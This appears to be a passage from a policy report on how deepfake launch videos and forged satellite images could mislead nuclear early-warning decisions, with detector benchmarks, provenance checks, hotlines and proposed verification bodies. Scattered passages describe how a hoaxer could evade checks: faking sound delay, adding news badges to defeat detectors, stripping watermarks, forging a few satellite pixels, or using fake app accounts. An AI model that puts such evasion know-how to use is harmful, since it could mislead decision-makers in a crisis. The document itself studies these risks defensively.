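A real launch near a town should produce more than one video, and clips from different angles are hard to fake consistently. Sound provides another test because it travels much more slowly than light. At about 340 metres a second, a ten-second delay between flash and bang means a distance of about 3.4 kilometres. In the airliner video, the bang arrived 10 to 10.5 seconds after the flash, which matched the distance that New York Times reporters had calculated from the plane's altitude and path. A fake is detectable if the roar of a distant launch starts at the same moment as the flame, but a careful hoaxer can add the delay.

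Seismometers are good at detecting large explosions but help little with a launch. Altmann calculated that sensors for detecting launches through ground vibration should be between 100 metres and one kilometre from each silo. It would be impractical to install them along every forest road that a mobile launcher might use. The missile's falling first stage also makes a sonic boom, but this reaches the ground more than four minutes after launch and perhaps 250 kilometres from the launch site.

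Infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, travels further. *Infrasound Detection of North Korea's Launch* (Gopalaswamy, 2009) examined a North Korean rocket launch using recordings from stations built to monitor nuclear tests. A station in Japan about 1,000 kilometres away detected the launch an hour later, but stations about 2,000 and 5,400 kilometres away did not, so the lack of a signal at a distant station does not refute a launch video. Smaller missiles are harder to detect, and a Scud-B can be detected from only 130 kilometres away. When several stations record a signal, their recordings can show whether its source was moving. *Infrasound from the 2009 and 2017 DPRK rocket launches* (Evers, Assink and Smets) uses that movement to tell a rocket from an explosion.

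| Check | Time | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Search for earlier copies | Probably one or two minutes | That the footage is old |
| Locating the scene | Minutes near Tehran, 20 minutes in Cairo, 19 months in Ukraine | That the place is not the one claimed |
| Shadows and weather | Perhaps ten minutes once the place is known | That the claimed time is wrong |
| Dated satellite images | Within a 24-hour investigation in Cairo | A range of months for the filming |
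| Infrasound | About an hour at 1,000 kilometres | That something took off |

With Cairo's luck, the first three checks would take about 32 minutes (2 + 20 + 10). That is about twice the 13 to 15 minutes that Technology for Global Security allowed for the president to decide, and an intercontinental missile would have landed by then. Adding people would not shorten the checks much, because the shadow check can't start until the location is known.

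### Can software recognise a fake?

Automatic detectors are meant to give an answer in seconds, without anyone having to work out where a video was filmed. Some look for fine pixel patterns that AI generators leave behind. Some run single frames through a general image-recognition model and add a small program trained to separate real from fake. Others measure how the picture changes from frame to frame, since generated objects may move unnaturally. The newest use models that combine vision and language, and many of these also explain their results in words.

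Detectors often score above 97% on the clean videos in older tests. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, built a harder test from 10,000 videos, including crime and war footage. They used fakes from recent generators and compressed every clip between one and 20 times to imitate reposting on platforms such as X, TikTok and WhatsApp. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine clips, the best of 18 detectors missed about 86% of the fakes.

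At their ordinary settings, the detectors made very different mistakes:

| Judge | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 (changes between frames) | 74% | 26% | 44% |
| Skyra-RL (vision and language) | 28% | 73% | 3% |
| WaveRep (pixel patterns) | 12% | 88% | 0.5% |
| FIRE (pixel patterns) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Human viewers, on 22 clips | 45% | 56% | 33% |

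FIRE labeled everything as fake, so it caught every fake. The human viewers were 212 students and 13 AI specialists, and the specialists did no better than the students.

Compression explains much of the failure, because platforms shrink videos by discarding the fine detail that some detectors need. WaveRep was good at ranking fakes above genuine clips before compression, but little better than guessing after five rounds of compression. Even without compression, detectors can do worse on videos from unfamiliar generators. *RobustSora* (2025) cites an earlier detector whose accuracy fell from 97% to 79% on material unlike its training data.

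In another test, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*) used nine AI generators to continue real videos of disasters, wars and other crises from their first frames. A hoaxer could do the same with a real photograph of a parked launcher. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, seven conventional detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, about what flagging 5% of the clips at random would catch.

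Liang and colleagues also imitated what happens to a clip as people share it. They compressed it again, halved its width and height, cut it to eight frames a second and added a news badge. The average share of fakes caught by five detector set-ups based on language models fell from 46% to 1.4%. Adding just the badge to compressed clips cut the share from 30% to 14%, although it changed nothing in the scene. A hoaxer who presents a launch clip as breaking news could therefore fool software as well as people.

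*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) introduces a detector that kept an average score above 92% on one test set under fairly strong compression. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. This result is encouraging, but compressing a clip once in a laboratory is a gentler test than the repeated reposting that Liu and colleagues simulated, and WaveRep started from a similar score before it failed.

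### What a verdict is worth when most posts are false

Suppose that 1,000 launch videos appear in a crisis. AI made 900 of them, and witnesses filmed the other 100. If D3 performs as it did for Liu and colleagues, it will flag:

900 × 0.74 ≈ 665 fakes, and 100 × 0.44 = 44 genuine videos

About 94% of the flagged videos are fake, which sounds impressive until one remembers that 90% of all the videos were. D3 passes the remaining 235 fakes and 56 genuine videos. The chance that a video it passes is genuine is therefore:

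56 / (56 + 235) ≈ 19%

WaveRep rarely flags genuine videos as AI-generated, but it misses so many fakes that passing the test raises a video's chance of being genuine only from 10% to 11%. An officer who took "no sign of AI" to mean "real" would be wrong about four out of five of all the videos tested.

Even a perfect AI detector should pass old footage, such as a video of last year's missile exercise, because it is a genuine recording. If half of the 900 false videos were old footage and D3 passed them as often as other genuine recordings, the chance that a video it passed showed a real launch would fall to about 13%.

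These calculations assume that a crisis would bring the same mix of videos as the test. A frightened person's real video may be even more likely to be wrongly called fake. Liu and colleagues deliberately included genuine clips with hunting autofocus, grainy low-light pictures and skewed moving objects, because these flaws look like errors in AI-generated video. Someone filming a launch at night with a shaking phone could easily produce all three flaws.

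### Signed records and watermarks

Recording where a file came from is an alternative to looking for signs of forgery. C2PA is an open standard for these records, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of the device, the time and any edits. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature against a public certificate.

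A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the holder of that key signed it, but not that the scene was real. Somebody could point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake launch, or set the camera's clock to the wrong time. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken.

Most records of a video's origin are lost when it is posted on social media. Platforms normally compress the video, and the compressed copy no longer matches the original's hash. Exposing the Invisible, a guide to online investigation, notes that most platforms also strip a video's metadata before publishing it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was not real.

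A missing record therefore says almost nothing about a witness. Many phones do not sign videos, and a frightened person may send a clip through a messaging app to a relative, who films it off the screen and posts it. Suppose that 5% of genuine launch videos still carry a valid record when an officer sees them, compared with 1% of fakes. The likelihood ratio for a missing record is:

0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96

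That ratio is so close to one that the officer's estimate should hardly change. A valid record would be more informative, but rare. Signing works much better for senders who prepare in advance, such as news agencies and ministries, than for passers-by.

A watermark, by contrast, is a pattern the generator hides in the picture itself. It can survive some compression, and finding it is good evidence that the company's AI tool made or altered the clip. But a hoaxer can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or remove the pattern, as RobustSora did to build its test. Shin (2026), in *AI in the Age of Fake (Imagined) Content*, notes that China and South Korea now require labels on AI-generated material, but that new generators often defeat technical safeguards within months.

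A watermark can even discredit a genuine video. Somebody who wanted to hide a real launcher movement could use an AI tool to make a tiny change to a witness's clip, then circulate the watermarked version. A quick check would then detect the AI watermark, even though the footage shows a real event.

### A launcher drawn on a satellite image

Somebody could back up a false launcher sighting with a forged satellite image. Faking a launcher would take far less work than faking a whole landscape, which researchers have already done. In a 2021 study of "deepfake geography", they turned a map of Tacoma, Washington, into fake satellite images that looked like Seattle or Beijing.

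Planet, an American company, photographs most of the world's land roughly once a day, at about three metres per pixel. A Topol-M container would be about eight pixels long and one or two wide, so a forger would need to change only a dozen or so pixels, leaving the surrounding roads, trees and shadows authentic. In a sharper image with 30-centimetre pixels, the container would be 76 pixels long, and the forger would have to get its shape and shadow right.

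Some checks on such an image are quick. Satellite orbits are public, so an analyst can work out within minutes whether the named satellite was over the location at the stated time. The company can compare the picture with the original in its archive, if someone there can be reached quickly. Either check could expose a careless forgery before many people had acted on it.

A second image provider offers an independent check because it has its own satellites and archive, which a forger would have to break into separately. If its picture from almost the same moment shows an empty road where the first showed a launcher, the first image is probably false. But an empty road two hours later is equally consistent with a fake launcher and a real one that has driven away. A second provider is much more useful for checking things that don't move, such as a crater, a burned launch site or a new building.

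A fresh image may also take hours to arrive. Radar satellites can capture images through cloud and darkness, but they too must be in the right place. If a second image arrives in time, it can also expose a fake image of calm, which Coda Story describes as a way to hide an attack.

### When a genuine report looks fake

The Cairo launcher was real, but Egyptian media dismissed the video as old footage. A pro-government website pointed to a copy on a woman's Facebook page dated February 2011. Van Ess's group noticed that Facebook showed two dates for the post, which suggested somebody had backdated it. By then the man who filmed the launcher had deleted his video after the military intervened, and a researcher who defended it faced accusations of inventing the story. It took a day to prove that the video was recent, whereas the false debunking had been quick and simple.

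People make the same mistake without official encouragement. In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers called genuine crisis videos AI-generated in 22.8% of their judgements. For 633 generated videos, all five reviewers judged the video to be real. Telling people to be more suspicious might help them catch more fakes, but it would probably also make them reject more genuine videos.

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, he said the doubt would affect operations and the country's ability to unite to deter or defend against an attack. He gave an anecdote about AI pranks by his own staff that outsiders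 "probably couldn't tell" from reality, but no measure of how far trust had fallen. A few weeks later, CNN revealed that an analyst at his command had trusted a chatbot too much and produced the false report about a Chinese ship, so the same organisation can have problems with both too little trust and too much.

Wrongly dismissing a real launch video does little harm to a country whose satellites will detect the launch anyway. It may be more dangerous to dismiss real footage that should reassure the country, such as a film of launchers parked at their base.

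### What can be settled before a decision?

A government with good satellites can refute an invented launch within about 15 minutes, using its sensors rather than the video. In the same time, anyone with a search engine can expose a well-known old clip, and a lucky investigator might show that a video was filmed in a different country than claimed.

Investigators will usually need hours to check a new video shot in an unidentified forest, and they may never work out where it was filmed. Checking a launcher sighting can take just as long. Video analysis cannot show whether the missile on a launcher has a nuclear warhead.

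An officer who sees an unchecked clip during an alarm therefore has no good reason to call it real or fake. The safest course is to give it a likelihood ratio close to one, which leaves the sensor-based assessment nearly unchanged.

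## Which rules and institutions could keep false reports out of nuclear decisions?

An officer who has to judge an unchecked video during an alarm will sometimes get it wrong, so governments would do better to decide in advance how much such material should count. Some safeguards are rules inside one state's warning system, while others depend on rival governments, social-media companies or the agencies that send public alerts. They can be compared by which entry point they close (an officer's screen, software that merges sources, a public alert or a leader's phone), how fast they work, how many real warnings they would make a state miss, and whether they exist.

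### Rules for the people who assess a warning

The simplest rule would be that social-media posts never count as confirmation of an attack, however many there are. It would take no time to apply, but it could fail if it covered only the posts themselves. Under NORAD's older practice, as Blair described it, strategic intelligence could be one of the two sources behind a high-confidence assessment. Under such a practice, an intelligence report based on posts could supply the confirmation even if no warning officer had looked at a post, so the rule would have to cover those reports too.

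| Rule | Entry point it closes | Speed | Cost in real warnings | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts never confirm an attack | Officers' screens, and software if the rule covers reports based on posts | Immediate | Very small for a state with good sensors | No government seems to have published one |
| Every claim carries its source and any AI content | Merging software | Seconds to read | None, unless readers dismiss everything with a label | In part |
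| Copies count once | Merging software | Seconds | Small | Unknown in warning centres |
| Only verified data in emergency conferences | Officers' screens, merging software | Immediate | Large if "verified" means confirmed by a second sensor | Proposed |
| People make the assessment | Merging software | Slower than a machine | Some, when people overlook a signal | Largely, by practice |
| Time to check before a decision | All four | Adds minutes or more | None, but silo-based missiles may be lost | Optional for a US president |

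Labels are easy to add, but they must stay attached to the claims they describe. Each claim would need its own, such as "one post, unknown account, not checked". A US directive on sourcing already requires intelligence analysts to cite and describe their sources in finished reports, yet the false report about the Chinese ship still got through. Dumbacher wants agencies to better track the origin of AI-derived information and adopt a standard way of telling policymakers when data are synthetic or altered.

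Counting copies once is mainly a job for software. A program can compute a fingerprint of a video that changes only slightly when somebody compresses or crops it, and then treat clips with similar fingerprints as one item. It will sometimes merge two genuine clips by people who stood side by side, but that mistake is mild. Take the earlier example, in which a satellite alarm gives odds of 0.1 and each independent video has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Two independent clips should give:

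0.1 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 0.324, and 0.324 / 1.324 ≈ 24%

Merging them gives 15% instead. Treating ten copies as ten witnesses gave 97%, so when the software is unsure it should merge.

Dumbacher also proposes that participants in critical national security conference calls consider only verified and unaltered data. If "verified" meant confirmed by another sensor, this would exclude the satellite alarm, because the first conference meets before radars can detect any missiles. A more workable rule would admit only data whose sender and route the centre can authenticate. That would exclude a stranger's video, but it would not have excluded the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980, which came from NORAD's own computers.

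Specialists disagree about how much of the assessment to automate. Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning altogether and keep launch confirmation only partly automated. Agahi would let AI help verify launches, as long as it supports human judgement rather than replacing it. The risk from false posts depends mainly on what data the software uses. A government could allow programs in its warning centre that use only sensor data and exclude those that also take in intelligence reports.

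American policy requires a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which Dumbacher cites. That commitment covers the launch decision, but not who, or what, assesses the warning. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that even on launch decisions, governments have disavowed the idea of an algorithm acting alone but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

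More time to decide would help against every kind of false report. Dumbacher suggests requiring presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or setting aside time for intelligence staff to validate the information behind a decision. A delay before a first strike would do little harm, because the president does not have to decide before an incoming missile lands. It would also guard against a leader who wants to strike because of a false report that enemy launchers have moved.

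Retaliation is harder to delay, because a rule requiring radar evidence could leave the president as little as two minutes to decide. Technology for Global Security lists more fundamental changes that would make waiting safer, including lower alert levels, storing warheads apart from missiles, and promising not to use nuclear weapons first. These would reduce the danger from every kind of false alarm, but governments are unlikely to adopt them just to guard against false social-media reports.

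None of the other rules does much about false reports that a president sees on a phone. Nobody can realistically stop a president from looking at one, but the officer giving the briefing could begin by saying which alarming posts are circulating and whether any sensor data supports them. This might take twenty seconds, and it would require someone on the staff to know which posts are circulating.

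### Should a warning centre read posts at all?

The workshop left this question open. One way to approach it is to ask how many real warnings a state would lose by ignoring social media. Suppose that a state's sensors would miss one real attack in a hundred, and that posts would appear in time in 90% of real attacks, whether or not the sensors worked. Ignoring posts would then cost the state a possible warning in:

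0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of real attacks

If the sensors would miss half of all attacks, the figure is 45%. Both figures are upper limits, because the state would also have to recognise the real posts among the fakes. Still, they differ so much that the same rule can't suit both the United States and North Korea.

A compromise is to treat a post only as a reason to recheck the sensor data. An officer who hears about a launch video would ask the sensor operators whether they detected anything at that place and time, and then rely entirely on their answer. This keeps most of the benefit of reading posts, since the operators would get a second chance to notice a real launch they had overlooked and would find no record of a fake one.

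The weakness is that people told to search for a launch may find one in the noise. If a centre rechecked ten posts a day, and one recheck in a thousand wrongly turned up a launch, the extra false alarms would come to:

10 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 3.7 a year

A supervisor could reduce this number by asking about several places at once, without saying which one the posts named, and by keeping the usual standard for calling a signal a launch. Launcher sightings are also difficult because checking one may mean pointing a satellite at a particular road, so a hoaxer who understood the rule could draw a satellite away from somewhere more important.

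A state with good sensors would probably do best to keep posts away from the teams that have three minutes to report how confident they are in a warning, and to have a separate intelligence group follow the posts and request rechecks. A state with poor sensors cannot safely ignore posts, but it has even more reason not to act on them alone.

### Asking the other side

A government worried by a report can ask its rival about it. The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963 and carries written messages, which are easier to translate accurately than speech. The two governments also have nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange routine notices. Neither the hotline nor the centres arose from a formal treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, so neither depends on a treaty remaining in force.

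A denial alone is weak evidence, because a state that was attacking would probably deny it too. Suppose that innocent governments deny an attack 99% of the time and attackers 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a denial is:

0.9 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91

That would lower a 9% probability of attack only to 8%. Details that the worried government can check, such as the launch site and target area of a single test missile, are far more useful. A hotline is also better suited to a rumour about launchers, which may last for hours, than to a reported launch, where the first reply might arrive after the decision has been made.

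Governments do not always use the hotlines they have. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly admitted it only two days later. The two armies have their own hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the launch immediately.

The links between Washington and Beijing are weaker. The two governments agreed to set up a presidential hotline in 1998 and a defence hotline in 2008, so Dumbacher's claim that no hotline exists between them is too strong. The greater problem has been getting an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

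Formal nuclear talks between the United States and China have been rare too. According to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their last meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, and China chose not to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 officials from both countries met quietly to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing.

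Several proposals from the second half of 2026 could improve these links. In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either capital with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The group proposed putting nuclear systems off limits and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) says the group's dialogue helps inform official discussions.

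Later that month, US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The line might help with a deepfake of a launch, but only if both sides agreed that AI-made reports counted as incidents. An old missile video with a new caption involves no AI and could be just as alarming, so a line for any false report of military action would be more useful than one limited to AI.

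In November, former American officials went to Beijing for a third round of unofficial talks on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state searches its own nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to mistaken use. NTI (2026), the American group that led the delegation, reports that participants worked on principles for such reviews and compared views on how AI might add to the risk. A review could also test how a warning centre handles false posts. Reviews are easier for states to accept than a treaty because they don't have to reveal the results.

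On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today reports that their statement included no concrete steps. But the dialogue gives officials from all three countries an occasion to discuss false reports, which they did not have a month earlier.

### Announcing launches in advance

False reports that call a real missile test an attack are among the harder ones to refute. If the launching state has announced the test, officers already know roughly when and where the missile will fly. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to give the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia has taken over the Soviet Union's obligations under the agreement.

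Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, says in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that launch notices let warning crews track a test and make them less likely to mistake it for an attack. The 1988 launch-notification agreement is separate from New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, and has no expiry date linked to it, although Korotchenko treats the notices as part of that treaty. The notices have continued. The United States told Russia about a Minuteman III test in November 2025, according to Russian officials cited by CGTN (2025). After another test on 3 March 2026, a month after New START expired, Moscow said the notification channels were working, according to C4Defence's *First Statement from Russia on the U.S. Minuteman III Test Launch* (2026).

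Advance notice of launches would rarely lead officers to dismiss a real warning. Each notice covers a particular missile flying to a particular area, so even if a state announced a test to disguise an attack, officers would still react if twenty missiles rose or one turned towards a city. But the notice has to reach the people on duty. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but nobody had told the crews, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase.

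Many other states have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 for announcing missile and space launches. It has 145 participants, according to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined. Pakistan does exchange notices of ballistic missile tests with India under a 2005 agreement, and China exchanges them with Russia under a 2009 agreement. China and the United States have no such agreement.

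On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile into the Pacific. A US official said that China had not warned every affected country, and that those it did warn had "only two hours' notice at best". China replied that its notice had been sufficient, according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reported that the US also complained that the notice had too little detail.

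Two hours' notice is plenty for a warning officer who receives the message, but it is much less useful for everyone else, including sailors, airlines and the governments that China did not tell. People in those countries might film the missile and post the video before any official could explain it.

In August the United States and 40 other countries asked all relevant states to announce such launches. RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) describes the appeal as a call for at least a day's notice and reports that Russia's foreign ministry rejected it as untenable. A US-Chinese version of the 1988 agreement would close a clear gap with little effort, since both militaries already know how to send such notices and China has accepted the principle in its dealings with Russia.

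### What ended with New START

The end of New START matters more for false reports about missile launchers than for false reports that a missile has been fired. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty gave each side a database of the numbers, types and locations of the other's long-range weapons, notices of changes, and inspections to check this information. This helped analysts learn how many launchers belonged at a base and what ordinary movements looked like, so they could recognise a claim that didn't fit, although it never showed where every launcher was at a given minute.

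Most of this had stopped by 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data and treaty notices, and the United States responded in kind. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that planners without such information will rely more on worst-case assumptions. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not answered Russia's offer to keep observing its main limits informally, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Twelve days later a senior US official denied any "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

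Inspectors are unlikely to return soon. The Federation of American Scientists describes an alternative called Cooperative Technical Means, in which states would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's missiles, bombers and mobile launchers. START I, signed in 1991, offers a model for making this useful in a crisis. It let each side ask to see some of the other's road-mobile launchers. The other side then had twelve hours to display them in the open, beside shelters with their roofs open. A state accused of dispersing its launchers could voluntarily display them in the same way. This would be too slow to refute a reported launch, but it could end a rumour about a missile base that might otherwise last for days.

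The accused state would have to bring its launchers out of hiding just when it might fear an attack. Showing only a few would reduce the risk but prove less.

### The data centre that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a joint data exchange centre in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked there together and shared what their warning systems detected about missile and space launches. A Russian officer who saw a false report of an American launch could have asked an American colleague what the US satellites showed.

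The two governments had already tried the idea on a small scale. In late 1999, because both feared that computers would fail at the start of the new year, Russian officers spent several weeks at an American base in Colorado, watching warning data with their hosts. They saw Russia fire short-range missiles at Chechnya, and nobody mistook these for an attack on the United States. The permanent centre never opened, because disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it for years and relations then became too poor to revive it.

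The centre would have worked within minutes and required no new satellites. But each government would have chosen what to share, so a state planning an attack could have withheld or falsified its data. The centre would therefore have been good at explaining innocent launches but much worse at proving that no attack was under way. That would still be valuable, because almost every alarm has an innocent explanation. With Russia at war in Ukraine, a shared building in Moscow looks implausible, but secure video links between existing warning centres might serve the same purpose.

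### An international body to check reports

The workshop group that imagined a NATO-Russia crisis proposed a new international organisation to check whether missiles were really in the air. According to Technology for Global Security, the organisation would build on something the United States and Russia had already discussed, presumably the Moscow centre. Military leaders from both countries, and perhaps from other nuclear states, would run it. The group wanted a new body because it thought people saw the UN Security Council as tarnished, and it limited the body to providing information so that nobody would have much reason to corrupt it.

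The organisation would collect evidence from sensors that can detect launches or explosions, and from several million people who had downloaded an app. App users could report what they saw or answer questions, such as whether they had seen a launch nearby. Staff would then look for clusters of reports and compare them with other evidence. For example, the group thought a seismic signal together with three reports of a trail in the sky would be worth investigating. Finally, the organisation would send the same account to the leaders of all the nuclear powers and post its main points on social media to calm the public.

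False reports sent through the app are the most obvious problem. Suppose that the organisation asks 10,000 people near a missile base whether they have seen a launch, and one in a thousand says yes by mistake:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

That is already more than three, so honest mistakes alone would exceed a fixed threshold whenever the organisation asked enough people. A percentage would work better. If 5% of people near a real launch noticed it, 500 would say yes, and a threshold of 1%, or 100 people, would easily separate a real launch from honest mistakes. But a hoaxer could pass that threshold with about 90 fake accounts claiming to be in the area.

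The seismic signal adds less protection than it appears to. The world has roughly 13,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 5 a year, or about 35 a day, and aircraft leave trails everywhere, so the two can coincide by chance. Seismometers also help little in detecting launches unless they are very close to the missile. The combination would therefore be a better test for a large explosion than for a launch.

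The app could be more useful for refuting a report than for confirming one. If thousands of people who were awake near a base said they had seen nothing, a launch there would be unlikely. This would work best near towns in open countries. Mobile launchers operate in places with few people, and China, Russia or North Korea could block the app or order people to report that they had seen nothing.

Speed is another difficulty. If the organisation took two minutes to notice a cluster of reports, three to question people nearby, five to compare their answers with other data and two to write to the leaders, its message would arrive after 12 minutes, by which time an American president would already have had the STRATCOM briefing. To be faster, it would need its own infrared satellites, which cost billions of dollars, or live data from states that have them.

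With live data from states, the organisation could appear to confirm a false alarm that it was only repeating. If an American satellite mistook sunlight for a launch, and the organisation passed on the detection in its own message, officers in Washington might take the message as independent confirmation of their own alarm. The message would have to show which state's sensors it relied on, but states may not want rivals to learn what their satellites can detect.

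If everyone received identical messages, no government could suspect that its rival had been told something different. But a mistake would also reach every nuclear power at once, and each might raise its alert and then see the others doing the same. The organisation could reduce this danger by reporting only what it had observed, without any judgement about an attack. "No heat detected at this base between 10:02 and 10:09" is safer than "we think this is what is going on", which is close to the workshop group's suggested wording.

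The states with the weakest sensors, such as North Korea, would gain most from outside information, but they would have particular reason to distrust a body run by American and Russian officers. The United States would be more likely to trust such a body but would seldom need its information.

The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban from Vienna offers a partial precedent. It shares the same seismic, infrasound and radiation data with all the states that have signed the treaty, and many trust its findings. But it is too slow for early warning, since even its first automatic lists of seismic events take an hour or more. It also depends on host countries to keep sending data. In August 2019, days after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data.

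### Hayes's warning network

Eight months before the workshop, Hayes proposed an independent global early-warning system that nuclear states could use to check social-media storms and their own sensors. It resembles the workshop's organisation but relies less on the general public.

| | The workshop's organisation | Hayes's network |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Launch and explosion sensors | Seismometers, fixed cameras, small private satellites, sensors of non-nuclear states |
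| Human observers | Millions of app users | Trained reporters in cities, volunteer teams with phones near launch sites |
| Social media | Looks for storms as they form | Checks whether storms are true |
| Other data | None specified | An index of world leaders' emotional state |
| Who runs it | Officers from nuclear states | Undecided, but independent and impartial |

Fixed cameras are the most promising safeguard. A camera that showed a missile silo with its lid closed would refute within seconds a claim that a missile had just left it, and nobody would have to interpret a heat signal. But fixed cameras cannot follow mobile launchers or submarines, and a hacker or the state that owned the silo could replace the live picture with a recording. States would also have to permit cameras near their missiles. Volunteers who filmed a Russian or Chinese missile base without permission would risk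 arrest for spying.

Trained reporters would make fewer honest mistakes than app users and would be harder to impersonate. The emotional index seems a poor idea for this purpose. The research project GDELT tested it by mining public material to track world leaders' moods every fifteen minutes. False reports could distort the index, and fifteen minutes is about as long as a president has to decide.

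Hayes hoped that a working network would persuade nuclear states to be more open about their forces. Hayes also cites a more modest suggestion by Bruce Blair, to extend the US-Russian risk reduction centres to other countries. Extending them would provide no independent evidence, but it would use existing equipment and procedures, and governments could begin with launch notices before trying anything more ambitious.

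### Slowing posts down

Hayes thinks social-media companies cannot solve the problem alone. Their usual methods, closing accounts and encouraging other users to answer back, take days or weeks. A quicker approach is to slow all sharing. If 1,000 people have seen a false launch video and its audience doubles every five minutes, 8,000 people will have seen it after 15 minutes. If the platform slows sharing so that the audience doubles every ten minutes, about 2,800 will have seen it by then.

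Slowing the spread of posts would help prevent a panic, but it would protect a nuclear decision much less, because the one reader who could affect that decision may be among the first 1,000. It would be most useful during the hours in which a rumour about missile launchers reaches journalists, analysts and ministers.

In the workshop's India-Pakistan scenario, Technology for Global Security combined such a slowdown with a list of trusted scientific and government accounts whose messages would still spread at normal speed. The group admitted that this might not work and could have unintended effects. Platforms would have to agree on the list in advance and act together, since a rumour slowed on one could still spread on another.

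The list of trusted accounts is the weakest part of this plan. In May 2025 false material appeared on the accounts of an Indian minister, the Indian Army and Karachi port. All three would probably have qualified for the list, so the slowdown would have held back many people who could correct them. The list could also leave out accurate sources. In Hawaii, the earliest known public denial came from an agency employee's personal Facebook page, which no list would have included.

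Platforms already use some gentler measures. In 2020 WhatsApp limited messages that had been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and reported a 70% fall in such forwards. The limit applies to both true and false messages, so the company doesn't have to judge which are true. X relies on its users to write corrections, but most of the posts in the May 2025 sample had none. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved to a similar system in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme there. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission require large platforms to respond to a serious public threat, but the formal procedure could not finish within minutes.

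CSIS's *Part 2*, the second of two articles on nuclear disinformation, says that part of society would resist fact-checking whether governments, companies or groups of citizens oversaw it. Public trust in the US government was back at a record low in 2023. The article also cites an experiment in which evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction made some people believe more firmly that it did. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter rarely found this effect in later, larger experiments, so it is a weak argument against corrections, weaker than the problem of who would oversee them.

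The objection to letting governments slow posts about missiles is especially strong in a nuclear crisis. A government could use this power to hide its own preparations or to silence people who opposed a war. It might also suppress a true report that would have let people take shelter. A special switch for nuclear topics would raise these objections, most of which a general limit on forwarding would avoid. Platforms would also have little chance to practise using the switch, and a sudden slowdown could itself look like a sign of war.

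Agreed contacts between companies and governments seem less controversial. One social-media practitioner at the workshop said that if companies found something really bad about nuclear weapons, "who do we really tell is the question!" The answer became less clear in the United States in February 2025, when the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, which had shared warnings with platforms. This followed years of complaints that officials had pressed companies to censor lawful speech. A narrower arrangement could meet part of that objection. Companies would have a number to call at a warning centre or foreign ministry to report a suspicious surge of posts, and officials would have no right to ask for removals.

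### Public alerts that are harder to fake and quicker to cancel

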